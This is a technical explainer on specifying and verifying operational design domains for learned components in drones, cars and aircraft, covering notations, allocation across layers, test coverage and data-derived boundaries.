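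OpenODD, whose version 1.0.0 ASAM (2025) released on 3 April 2025, specifies how to structure and exchange an ODD. In the concept paper, ASAM keeps the language separate from the list of variables, which an author takes from an outside source such as PAS 1883, so whether an OpenODD file can include temperature depends on that list. The formats OpenODD supports include ASAM's language for test scenarios. According to ASAM's *Environment actors*, the weather structure in that language has optional fields for wind and for air temperature at ground level.

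Practice can be looser than the rules. Khastgir's annex includes the ODD for the Capri project's trial of automated vehicles in shared space at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allows wind "up to 15 m/s" and rainfall up to 10 mm/h. The wind limit has no averaging period or gust value, and the rainfall limit has no interval or area, although the same document requires all of these. A ten-minute mean of 15 m/s would be a near gale with much stronger gusts, while a 15 m/s gust could occur on an ordinary breezy day.

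### Tables, taxonomies and files

The simplest way to write a constraint down is a table of ranges. The drone's would look like this:

| Variable | Unit | Measurement | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | °C | at flight height, one-minute mean | −10 | 40 |
| Wind speed | m/s | at flight height, ten-minute mean | 0 | 10 |

Anyone can fill in or check such a table, but it omits the joint condition, so a dispatcher using only the table would launch at −5 °C in a wind of 9 m/s. Khastgir makes the same criticism of checklists. In his example, the table allows motorways, while the version in sentences can add that rain rules them out. Sentences can lose information too. The Capri checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but the version in sentences allows both without a depth limit.

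A taxonomy arranges variables in a tree, from "environmental conditions" down to "weather" and then "wind". Different organisations can then use the same words, and a city council can write a coarse ODD while a manufacturer writes a fine one. Under Khastgir's rules, anyone who allows a general category must cope with everything beneath it, and "particulates" includes sand, smoke and volcanic ash as well as fog. Ready-made bands also fit physical limits poorly. The drone's limit of 10 m/s falls inside the Beaufort band "fresh breeze" (8.0 to 10.7 m/s), so an author who used only the bands would have to forbid some winds the drone can handle or allow some that it cannot. A taxonomy also doesn't show how variables depend on one another. Christensen and colleagues call that second half of an ODD an "ontology".

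Machine-readable files can hold both halves. In a notation close to one of the two drafts in ASAM's concept paper, the drone's constraint takes three lines:

```
keep(temperature in [-10..40])
keep(mean_wind <= 10)
keep(temperature < 5 => mean_wind <= 9 + 0.2 * temperature)
```

Software can then compare one definition with another. In ASAM's example, a city's ODD includes fog and snow, but a vehicle's ODD covers only sun and rain, so the vehicle may not drive itself there.

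*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates an ODD written in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values, into logical formulas and adds the current situation. A solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true together, then checks the result. In the paper's example, a parking assistant needs a parking area longer than 12 metres on a curve. It must not operate where the surface has puddles or snow if the area also lies on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. The situation is a 13-metre area on a curve, covered in snow, on the shoulder. The solver finds no values that satisfy all the formulas, so the situation is outside the ODD. Snow alone would not have excluded it, so this is a joint condition like the drone's. In tests of up to 5,000 situations against a definition with 1,000 variables, the running time grew roughly in proportion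 to the number of situations.

The same tool can test an ODD without any situation, to see whether its conditions contradict one another. This catches a file with the minimum and maximum temperature swapped, but it can miss a mistyped number. If an engineer types 2 instead of 0.2 for the fall in the drone's wind limit per degree of cooling, the limit reaches zero at 0 °C and the drone can never fly in frost. The solver finds no contradiction, because warm days still satisfy the formulas.

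Conditional statements are easy to get wrong, even for the people who design the language. One example in ASAM's concept paper is supposed to allow speeds up to 80 km/h in general but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The second draft notation correctly rules out high speed in heavy fog, but then declares low speed suitable "except when" there is heavy fog. A computer applying this literally would forbid driving in heavy fog at any speed.

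### Polytopes and probabilities

Mathematicians would describe the drone's constraint as a convex polytope, a region bounded by flat faces and without dents. Each face is one linear inequality, and together they take the form $A e \leq b$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} T \\ w \end{pmatrix} \leq \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 40 \\ 0 \\ 10 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

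The first four rows are the separate ranges, and the last is the joint condition. The condition "if $T < 5$" is no longer needed, because above 5 °C the last row permits more than 10 m/s and the fourth row sets the limit. The region is a rectangle with one corner cut off. This form suits verification and optimisation because computers handle linear inequalities quickly, even with hundreds of variables, and the distance from a given day to the nearest limit is easy to calculate.

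A convex polytope can't have a gap in the middle, because if it contains two points, it contains everything on the straight line between them. A camera that relies on sunlight by day and on its own lamp after dark might work above 2,000 lux and below 1 lux, which are Khastgir's thresholds for day and night, but fail at dusk. Any convex region that includes both day and night also includes dusk, but a constraint can exclude it by joining several polytopes with "or". Curved limits are a milder problem. The wind limit of the drone's backup controller varies with the square root of air density, and engineers can approximate that curve with short straight edges drawn on the safe side. Christensen and colleagues nevertheless reject polytopes for ODDs derived from data, because a convex hull around recorded flights may enclose conditions that don't belong in the ODD. They use kernels (smooth bumps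 centred on recorded conditions) instead.

The joint condition removes only 4.5 per cent of the rectangle's area. That says little about how many deliveries it will cancel, since cold and windy days may be common in one town and rare in another. To answer this, the engineers need a probability distribution $p(e)$ over conditions. The share of time when the drone may fly is

$$P(e \in C) = \int_C p(e)\, de.$$

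Kaakai and colleagues include such distributions of occurrence in an aviation ODD where relevant, alongside the range of each parameter. The distributions help engineers collect training data in the right proportions and estimate how often rare combinations will occur, provided that the distribution is a joint one and reflects the links between variables described earlier.

A distribution is a poor substitute for a limit. Suppose the landing-pad detector misses 20 per cent of pads in cold and windy hours, which make up 4 per cent of the year, and 0.2 per cent at other times. It misses about 1 per cent over the whole year, but in a town where 12 per cent of hours are cold and windy, the same detector misses about 2.6 per cent. A constraint based on either average would not stop the drone from flying when the detector is most likely to fail. ASAM's concept paper accordingly makes a yes-or-no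 boundary part of the core language and makes probability optional.

### Statements that promise a result

All these forms describe conditions. None of them contains what the component achieves under those conditions, which is half of an environmental constraint. An assume-guarantee statement puts the two halves in one sentence. For the landing-pad detector it might be

$$e \in C \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \leq 0.3 \text{ m},$$

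or in words, if the conditions hold, the estimated position of the pad is within 30 centimetres of its true position. The set $C$ can take any of the forms above, from a table to a polytope. A perception contract is a more detailed relative of this statement, with a bound that can differ for each true state.

Such statements are especially useful because they can be combined. Suppose the compensator is guaranteed to land the drone within 0.4 metres of the estimated position, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 0.3 metres and that wind and temperature are within the compensator's limits. The detector's guarantee satisfies the compensator's assumption about accuracy, so together they land the drone within 0.7 metres of the pad's centre whenever the conditions for both components hold. An engineer can also swap in a new detector without repeating the argument, provided that it guarantees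 at least the same accuracy in at least the same conditions. Contracts can also include time. Rafie and colleagues cite work that uses signal temporal logic, a notation for how quantities change over time, to write safety contracts for traffic. This notation can express a rule such as "the error never exceeds 0.3 metres for longer than half a second".

The statement can be true however badly the component behaves outside $C$, but it is only an assertion until someone proves or tests it. For a learned component, the evidence usually cannot support "always within 30 centimetres", so engineers are tempted to write "in 99.9 per cent of images" instead. This weaker guarantee is much less useful than it looks. At ten images a second, a one-minute descent contains 600 estimates, of which 0.6 on average would break the bound. The effect depends on whether the errors come singly, so that the controller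 can average them out, or in a row, as when the drone passes over a patch of glare.

### Variables that nobody listed

Suppose the drone sets out at −1 °C in a wind of 3 m/s and meets freezing drizzle. Ice builds up on the rotors and they lose lift. $C(-1, 3)$ is still true, because the predicate contains only temperature and wind, and better notation would not change that.

Kaakai and colleagues call data of this kind "novelty", meaning points that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if it included another parameter. Engineers can also make the opposite mistake. If test flights at 11 m/s go well whenever the wind is steady, the engineers have excluded conditions the drone can handle, because they recorded wind speed and not gustiness. Both kinds of data are clues to a missing variable, but engineers can lose an aircraft collecting the first kind.

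ISO states that in all practical cases an operational design domain (ODD) will not cover every attribute of the environment where a vehicle operates. ASAM agrees that no list can be exhaustive and asks for relative completeness, which means that whoever writes the ODD picks a reference list and places every item on it either inside or outside the ODD. This prevents people from forgetting a listed condition such as hail. It doesn't help with conditions the reference list lacks, and Khastgir's list includes freezing rain only as an optional item.

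Another response is to change the default. ASAM calls a definition permissive if it allows anything the author doesn't mention, and restrictive if it forbids it. ASAM recommends restrictive definitions, quoting a 2020 report from MUSICC, a British project that catalogued test scenarios, which argues that engineers can hardly have designed a system specifically for a feature they did not foresee. This is the right default for assigning responsibility, because it makes clear that nobody claimed the drone would work in freezing drizzle. But it doesn't stop the drone from taking off, because the program that evaluates the constraint has no input for drizzle and still returns "true".

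Khastgir also requires that an ODD definition be extensible, and expects developers to add attributes and widen their ranges as they go. His bands for wind, rain, snow and cloud, together with his three levels of light, already give 4,680 combinations, counting "no rain" and "no snow" as bands. Some of these are impossible, such as a cloudburst from a clear sky, but adding five bands of temperature would still multiply the total by five. Each new variable also needs a sensor or a forecast, and evidence that the component works across its range. Khastgir treats all attributes as equally important, which doesn't help developers decide when to stop adding them.

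ISO draws a more practical conclusion from incompleteness, which is that the boundary should be objective and the vehicle should carry out a fallback when it crosses that boundary. This works when the machine measures the variable that takes it outside its ODD. For variables it doesn't measure, engineers can set limits on effects as well as causes. Fog, smoke, dust and a dirty lens all reduce an image's contrast. Ice, thin air and a weak battery all reduce a drone's spare thrust. A limit on contrast or spare thrust therefore covers causes that nobody thought of. The drawback is that forecasts include weather but not the drone's spare thrust, and by the time spare thrust drops, the drone is already flying with ice on its rotors.

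## From a limit on the whole system to a limit on the learned component

The constraint in the previous section, which uses invented figures, lets the delivery drone fly in a mean wind of up to 10 m/s on a mild day, but the drone's learned compensator trained only in winds of up to 8 m/s. Before anyone can test the compensator properly, the engineers have to decide how much of the drone's wind range it must handle and which other part of the drone will handle the rest.

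Aviation engineers call this step allocation. They already divide an aircraft's requirements among its systems, subsystems, and software and hardware items, and Kaakai and colleagues divide its operational domain (OD) in the same way. They allocate the product's OD to a subsystem, then to an ML constituent and finally to the model inside it, so each layer has its own ODD. The drone's flight-control subsystem would have to handle the full range of 0 to 10 m/s. The learned model could keep its limit of 8 m/s, provided the backup controller flies the drone when that limit is exceeded.

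The limit on a lower layer is seldom identical to the limit on the layer above it. In sunshine and 40 °C air, the drone's camera might reach 60 °C inside its closed housing (another invented figure). The temperature range for the camera, and for the images used to train the detector, therefore has to include the temperatures reached inside the housing.

### A take-off envelope, layer by layer

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate allocation with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number at which an aircraft must work. In their example, a learned subsystem helps only during take-off, in the low, slow part of the envelope. Its ML constituent must work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and at altitudes from −1,300 feet, just low enough for an airstrip beside the Dead Sea, to 15,000 feet.

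This ODD has five sides instead of forming a rectangle because it excludes the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet. An aircraft preparing to take off is on a runway, and no airport has a runway that high. Excluding the corner places a joint condition on speed and altitude, like the one that lowers the drone's wind limit in the cold.

The designers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train the model there, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet, while the constituent's ODD still starts at −1,300 feet. The constituent must therefore accept inputs from between −1,300 and 0 feet, keep them from reaching the model, and produce its output another way, for example with a conventional formula. If no such formula exists, the constituent's lower limit has to rise to 0 feet, and the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft must be told.

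That limit would matter in practice, because Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lies 11 feet below sea level. Aircraft instruments commonly use pressure altitude, which they calculate from air pressure. If the limit refers to pressure altitude, whether an airport falls within it depends on the weather. An airport at sea level, for example, has a pressure altitude of about −720 feet when the air pressure is 1,040 hectopascals, as it can be on a calm winter day.

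The upper speed limit causes a different problem, because heavy aircraft such as freighters can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to leave out cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that is discovered in service. In the second case, the ODD as operated extends to Mach 0.5. Correcting the document is easy, but the model has no training data between Mach 0.4 and 0.5, so the designers must also collect new data, retrain the model and run new tests.

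### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a component may receive into six categories. The examples in the table apply to the take-off model, whose ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 0 feet upwards.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at an extreme of its range | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
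| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their extremes together | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Data that fall inside the ODD because of an error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside every stated range that a missing parameter would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" extreme value, but its worked example refers to two or more. The table follows the example because otherwise every edge case would also be a corner case.

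A data point's category depends on the layer. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, which also works at lower altitudes. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model and a corner case for the constituent. Testers who report covering "all corner cases" therefore have to say which layer they mean.

Inliers are hard to catch because a range check accepts them. In the table's example, the aircraft is at 20,000 feet, but the model receives an altitude of 2,000 feet and produces a control value for that altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing inputs from independent sources, such as a second altimeter of a different type.

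### Why novelty reveals a missing variable

The take-off example of novelty is the hot-day case described earlier, in which a model without a temperature input responds as if the aircraft were slower. A short argument shows why neither more training nor tighter limits can solve this. Let $z$ stand for the listed variables and $v$ for an unlisted one. Two flights have the same $z$ but different values of $v$, and the correct outputs for them are $y_1$ and $y_2$. The model receives only $z$, so it gives the same output $f(z)$ both times, and

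$$|f(z) - y_1| + |f(z) - y_2| \geq |y_1 - y_2|.$$

The larger of the two errors is therefore at least half the difference between the correct outputs. Retraining can only move the error from hot days to cold ones. Tightening the limits on $z$ doesn't help either, because any limit that excludes the hot flight also excludes the cold one. Only $v$ distinguishes the two flights. Engineers can add $v$ to the model's inputs, so that the model can learn to handle hot days, or add it only to the ODD and exclude those days.

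An error inside the ODD does not prove that a variable is missing. The data point may be an inlier, or the model may have learned badly in that region. Engineers can collect more data at the same listed values and retrain the model. If the errors shrink, the model needed more examples. If they persist, it makes sense to sort the failures by season, time of day and place, and to look for a physical condition that differs between failures and successes.

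This has to happen during development and in reviews of service data. Kaakai and colleagues point out that an onboard monitor usually can't detect novelty, because engineers who knew which feature to measure would have included it in the ODD. At best, the monitor can detect an effect of the novelty, such as an output outside its permitted range.

### The draft standard for learned components in aviation

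Kaakai and colleagues developed this scheme for a process standard that is still a draft. The standard comes from a joint committee on artificial intelligence, formed in 2019 by SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for aviation equipment. EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The committee has already missed an earlier target of June 2026, set out in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration in August 2025. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from outsiders until mid-September, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists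 it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due by the end of June 2027.

The first issue of the draft standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to assurance level C. Assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. A runway detector on which an automatic landing depended entirely would probably rank above C, so the draft standard would not apply to it. Reinforcement learning will not be covered until the second issue. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation.

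Engineers have meanwhile applied the draft to real problems, including a camera that finds runways and a model that estimates a helicopter's weight.

### From weather limits to image requirements

A runway detector takes images as input, so a system limit such as "visibility above 5 kilometres" does not by itself determine which images to collect. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) translates system limits into image requirements for LARD, a public dataset of runway images. In the landing system it describes, a neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners, and a conventional calculation derives the aircraft's position from them.

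The first limits are geometric. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. Its attitude must also stay within limits, including a yaw of at most 10 degrees from the direction of the runway.

The yaw limit implies a wind limit. To stay on the centreline in a crosswind, a pilot points the nose partly into the wind, and the yaw angle $\psi$ satisfies $\sin\psi = w/v$ for a crosswind $w$ and an airspeed $v$. An airliner approaching at 140 knots reaches 10 degrees in a crosswind of about 24 knots, or 12.5 m/s. Airlines commonly allow stronger crosswinds than that on a dry runway, so on some days the aircraft could land but the camera system would be outside its ODD.

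The same yaw angle also moves the runway sideways in the picture by $f\tan\psi$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera 2,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, $f$ is about 1,730, so a yaw of 10 degrees moves the runway about 305 pixels from the centre. A dataset with every runway near the middle of the picture would cover only calm days.

For weather, Cappi and colleagues give the example of a system that must work from −5 to 40 °C, in mist or in bright sun, and they suggest translating these conditions into ranges of contrast and brightness. The fog formula given earlier can supply numbers. At a visibility of 5 kilometres, the upper end of what aviation calls mist, a runway 3 nautical miles away keeps less than 4 per cent of its clear-day contrast, while at 0.08 nautical miles it keeps more than 90 per cent. If tests show that the detector needs 20 per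 cent of clear-day contrast, the designers can require a visibility of about 10 kilometres, or accept mist and use the detector only for the last 1.4 nautical miles.

The translation is less reliable in the other direction. Low contrast can come from mist, dusk or a dirty lens, which look different in an image. Mist hides distant objects more than near ones, while dirt hides the same part of every picture. A training set could therefore contain the full range of contrast without a single misty image. Temperature has no single counterpart in an image. Its effects include sensor noise, snow on the grass and shimmer above hot tarmac, and each needs its own requirement.

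Cappi and colleagues then set four quality requirements for the data. The source must suit the task, the data must cover the operating conditions completely, each parameter must follow its specified distribution, and the labels must be accurate. The distribution may depend on the place, because Montreal and Toulouse have different weather. They also list features that should not affect detection, such as the seasonal colours of the ground around a runway. If analysis shows that the trained network relies on these features, the developers should change the training data or retrain the network.

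In this project, limits on the learned component also led to limits on the whole system. The team generated most of its images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic nights, so they restricted the landing system's ODD to clear daylight. They had already restricted it to approaches with a single candidate runway, fully visible and with standard markings, partly because an object detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can produce bad weather, but their published quality analysis covers only the clear-daylight version.

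Another weakness of the analysis is that the researchers checked the distributions by assuming that the test set represented the ODD and comparing the training set with it. This can show that the two sets are similar, but both may lack the same ODD conditions. The researchers left the question of how well synthetic images represent real ones for future work.

### A helicopter that estimates its own weight

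The helicopter project narrowed its model's domain more because of the data and the model than because of the aircraft. Helicopters have no onboard sensor for their weight, so operators estimate it by adding cautious figures for the empty machine, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. The network receives 25 successive readings of each parameter, taken twice a second.

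The domain starts as a box with a minimum and maximum for each parameter. The engineers may then cut away regions where they have too few flights or where the model performs badly. They express these cuts as rules, which can combine parameters, and the constituent marks its estimate as invalid when a rule applies. The paper does not give the resulting limits, so we don't know how much of the helicopter's flight envelope remains.

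Engineers may narrow a domain because they have little data for a region or because the model performs badly there. If data are lacking, more flights may allow them to restore the region. Cutting a region because the model performs badly removes its failures from the score. If the engineers use the same test flights to choose the cuts and calculate the final accuracy, the model will look better than it is, because some of the errors they removed were due to chance and others will occur elsewhere. They need to calculate the final accuracy from new flights.

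On the test data, the average error was 1.9 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3 per cent. Valot and colleagues also calculated how many test samples they needed to be 99 per cent sure that the true average error $m$ lay within 5 per cent of the measured one. The usual formula is

$$n > \left(\frac{2.576\,\sigma}{0.05\,m}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the errors. They report a minimum of 1,811 samples and had 2,110. The spread printed in the paper, 0.05, would give about 18,400 if it were on the same scale as the 1.9 per cent. A spread of about 0.016 reproduces 1,811 and also agrees with the paper's separate check by repeated resampling, so the printed value is probably a misprint or on a different scale.

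Even if 2,110 samples are enough to estimate the average, they cannot cover the domain. Dividing each of the 14 parameters into just "low" and "high" makes 16,384 combinations, so at least 87 per cent of them would have no test sample. Many of those combinations may be physically impossible, but the average does not show which ones, or how the model performs in the rare ones that can occur.

### How many trials would cover a domain?

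The delivery drone has fewer variables, but covering its domain is still expensive. Suppose its engineers divide the conditions into 5 bands of temperature, 5 of wind, 4 of rain and 4 of light, which makes 400 cells. In each cell they want to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of landings fail. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of $n$ independent landings without a failure would be $0.99^n$. This must be no more than 0.05, so

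$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

That means about 300 landings without failure in one cell and 120,000 across all 400 cells. At three minutes per landing, this takes 6,000 hours of flying, not counting the wait for the right weather.

The real number of landings is likely to be higher. If every cell had a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, about 20 of the 400 would still pass by luck. Having 95 per cent confidence in all the cells at once takes 895 landings in each, or 358,000 in total. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times better than required, would fail at least once in about 100 of the cells, and the engineers would have to continue testing there.

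The trials must also be independent. At ten images a second, the camera takes 300 pictures in 30 seconds, all of the same pad in the same light. If the results of $m$ pictures from one descent have a correlation of $\rho$, they are equivalent to only $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent trials. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 300 pictures are equivalent to about 1.1 trials. Cappi and colleagues raise a similar concern about training data, since a network trained on thousands of similar images of one runway can do well only on familiar views.

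No project of this size could run 120,000 landings, so engineers need a reason to test less. One possible reason is that making a condition more severe always raises the failure rate. If this is true of wind, tests in the strongest band also cover the four milder ones, leaving 80 cells and about 24,000 landings. Engineers need physics or evidence to support this assumption. Some of the thermal detectors in Aalborg, for example, did worse in April than in the much warmer August, so it would have been wrong to assume that warmer weather always made them worse.

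Separating the components also reduces testing. Suppose the landing-pad detector depended only on rain and light (16 cells) and the compensator only on temperature and wind (25 cells). The engineers could then test 41 cells instead of 400. Each component could use only half of the permitted failure rate and half of the permitted doubt, which raises the number of trials per cell to 736, but the total is still only about 30,000. The invented drone doesn't meet this condition, because wind tilts it and the tilt moves the camera's view. A mount that keeps the camera level could remove much of that dependence, which would reduce testing as well as help in flight.

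Software testers often cover every pair of values instead of every combination. Here, 25 well-chosen cells contain every pair of bands, such as each temperature with each wind, and take about 7,500 landings. This can reveal failures caused by two conditions together, but it may miss one that needs cold, wind and rain at once. Another method groups inputs that should produce the same behaviour and tests one from each group. Kaakai and colleagues note that engineers can combine such groups with their data categories. In programmed software, engineers can see from the code which inputs follow the same path, but a neural network has no comparably readable paths, so the grouping is an assumption that needs evidence.

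Sampling conditions as they occur in service takes much less testing, but it supports a weaker claim. About 300 landings without failure, on days chosen at random, show that the average failure rate is below 1 per cent. If all 400 cells were equally common, failing every time in one of them would raise the average by only a quarter of a percentage point. There would be a 47 per cent chance that none of the 300 landings fell in that cell.

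The engineers can also exclude cells from the ODD. Heavy rain at −10 °C hardly ever happens, so excluding it loses almost no deliveries and spares them 300 landings that they could probably never have arranged. A cold, windy dusk is a harder case because it may be too rare to test thoroughly but common enough in December for customers to notice when the drone stays on the ground.

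## Deriving the boundary from recorded data

A company that has flown drones for a year usually has a log of the temperature and wind on every flight. Engineers can compute a permitted region from this log instead of choosing the limits by judgement. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often turn to a learned model because they can't specify its operating domain well. They may therefore not know enough to write down that domain exactly.

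### Boxes, hulls and one-class classifiers

The simplest computed region is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each variable. The box ignores which values occurred together, so its corners may contain no records. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every record, cuts off these empty corners but still encloses any gap in the middle of the data. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, a work on chemical processes, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore treat staying inside the hull as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be valid.

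Their own method looks for gaps first. It draws a ball around each record and grows all the balls together. Records arranged in a ring soon join into a loop, but the hole in the middle closes only when the balls are much larger. A hole that persists over a wide range of sizes is probably a real feature of the data. If the program finds no holes or separate clusters, it uses the hull. Otherwise it trains a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns from acceptable examples alone. A setting called $\nu$ caps the share of training records that may fall outside the boundary. This protects against faulty records, but with $\nu = 0.05$ the classifier may also discard the 5 per cent of flights made in the least common weather.

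A hull can also be far too small. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that in two or more dimensions there are convex regions and distributions for which the hull of any finite sample contains very little of the probability. For example, if nearly all conditions lie exactly on a circle, the hull of the recorded ones is a polygon that meets the circle only at its corners, so almost every new condition falls outside it.

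### The kernel method

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) replace the hull with many smooth bumps. They have released the method as an open-source tool, autoSAFE. Engineers first label each record as acceptable or unacceptable, for example by whether the landing went well. They set some acceptable records aside for the last step and merge any of the others that differ by less than the sensors can resolve. Without merging, an hour of hovering in the same weather would add thousands of near-identical points and distort the result. Each remaining acceptable record becomes an anchor point.

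In this method $x$ means a point of recorded conditions, such as $x = (T, w)$, and not the machine's state. Each anchor $x_i = (T_i, w_i)$ gets a bump, or kernel, whose height at $x$ is the local affinity

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(T - T_i)^2}{\sigma_{T,i}^2} + \frac{(w - w_i)^2}{\sigma_{w,i}^2}\right]\right).$$

The affinity is 1 at the anchor, 0.61 one width $\sigma$ away along either axis, and 0.14 two widths away. The $N$ bumps combine into an overall affinity,

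$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

which has the same form as the chance that at least one of $N$ independent events happens. Two anchors that each contribute 0.4 give 0.64, so a point can score well without lying close to any one anchor. Tiny contributions add up in the same way. A thousand anchors that each contribute 0.001 together give 0.63.

The program sets the width of each bump from the spacing of the data. It measures the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour and takes the median. Where anchors are dense, the width approaches its maximum of $\sqrt{\ln N}$ times the median distance, or about 2.6 times for 1,000 anchors. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower bump.

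The program then corrects the bumps using the unacceptable records. If the affinity at any bad point exceeds a chosen cap $\xi$, the program finds the anchor that contributes most there, shrinks its bump by a fixed factor and checks again. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends with every recorded bad point at or below the cap.

The last step sets a threshold $\zeta$, and a condition belongs to the region if $\alpha(x) \geq \zeta$. Engineers choose a budget $\varepsilon$, the share of acceptable conditions that they are willing to exclude by mistake. They calculate the affinity of each of the $N_{\text{cal}}$ records they set aside, sort the results from the lowest up, and take the one in position

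$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon\,(N_{\text{cal}} + 1) \rfloor$$

as the threshold. With 199 records and a budget of 5 per cent, that is the tenth lowest. If the next acceptable record comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 5 per cent. A budget of 1 per cent needs at least 99 records.

This guarantee limits only how often the region excludes acceptable conditions, not how many dangerous ones it admits. It also fails if engineers split a log second by second, because a record taken one second after an anchor has an affinity close to 1. The threshold is then too high, and the region excludes more than 5 per cent of flights on new days. Holding back whole days of data avoids this.

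### Two flights and the gap between them

Suppose the invented drone has two successful flights on record, one on a dry, frosty day at −10 °C in a wind of 2 m/s, and one on a mild day at 10 °C and 6 m/s. Let both bumps have widths of 4 °C and 2 m/s, and let the threshold be 0.5. A day at 8 °C and 5 m/s has an affinity of $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.25)) \approx 0.78$, almost all of it from the mild flight, and lies inside the region. Halfway between the flights, at 0 °C and 4 m/s, each anchor contributes $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}(6.25 + 1)) \approx 0.027$, so

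$$\alpha = 1 - (1 - 0.027)^2 \approx 0.05,$$

and the region excludes that day. The convex hull of two points is the straight line between them, and this line passes through 0 °C and 4 m/s. The hull would therefore admit a day near freezing, when wet snow or freezing drizzle can put ice on the rotors, because one flight went well in dry cold and another in mild air.

Now a flight at 7 °C and 5 m/s fails. Its affinity is 0.67, so the program halves the mild anchor's squared widths until the affinity is within the cap of 0.1. The affinity falls to 0.44, 0.20 and then 0.04, leaving the anchor with widths of only 1.4 °C and 0.7 m/s. The day at 8 °C and 5 m/s now falls outside the boundary, which is sensible so close to a failure. But a day at 12 °C and 7 m/s, on the far side of the anchor, also falls outside, because a bump shrinks in every direction. In a denser log, neighbouring anchors would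 keep most such days inside.

The example needs fixed widths. With only two anchors, the automatic rule would treat the distance between them as the normal spacing of the data, and the affinity halfway between them would be at least 0.85. The rule can detect a gap only if the spacing between records on each side is much smaller than the gap.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on five invented regions whose true shapes they knew. Four have two variables: a square cut by a slanted line, a ring, two separate discs and a curved strip called the banana. The fifth has five variables. The researchers drew 1,000 anchors inside each region, then scored 100,000 test points from a box twice as wide. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every point inside the true region scores higher than every point outside it.

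| Method | Slanted edge | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method (autoSAFE) | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture (up to eight fitted bumps) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Distance to nearest records | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
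| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| Isolation forest (random splits) | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |

A Gaussian mixture beats the kernel method on all five shapes, and the plain distance to the nearest records does about as well as the kernel method. Christensen and colleagues argue for the method because its result doesn't depend on the order of the records, takes account of known bad points and comes with proofs. They don't claim that it estimates density better. The treatment of bad points is the clearer advantage, since some of the other benefits are available elsewhere. A kernel density estimate also adds up one term per record, so the order makes no difference beyond rounding, and engineers could set its threshold from held-out records in the same way.

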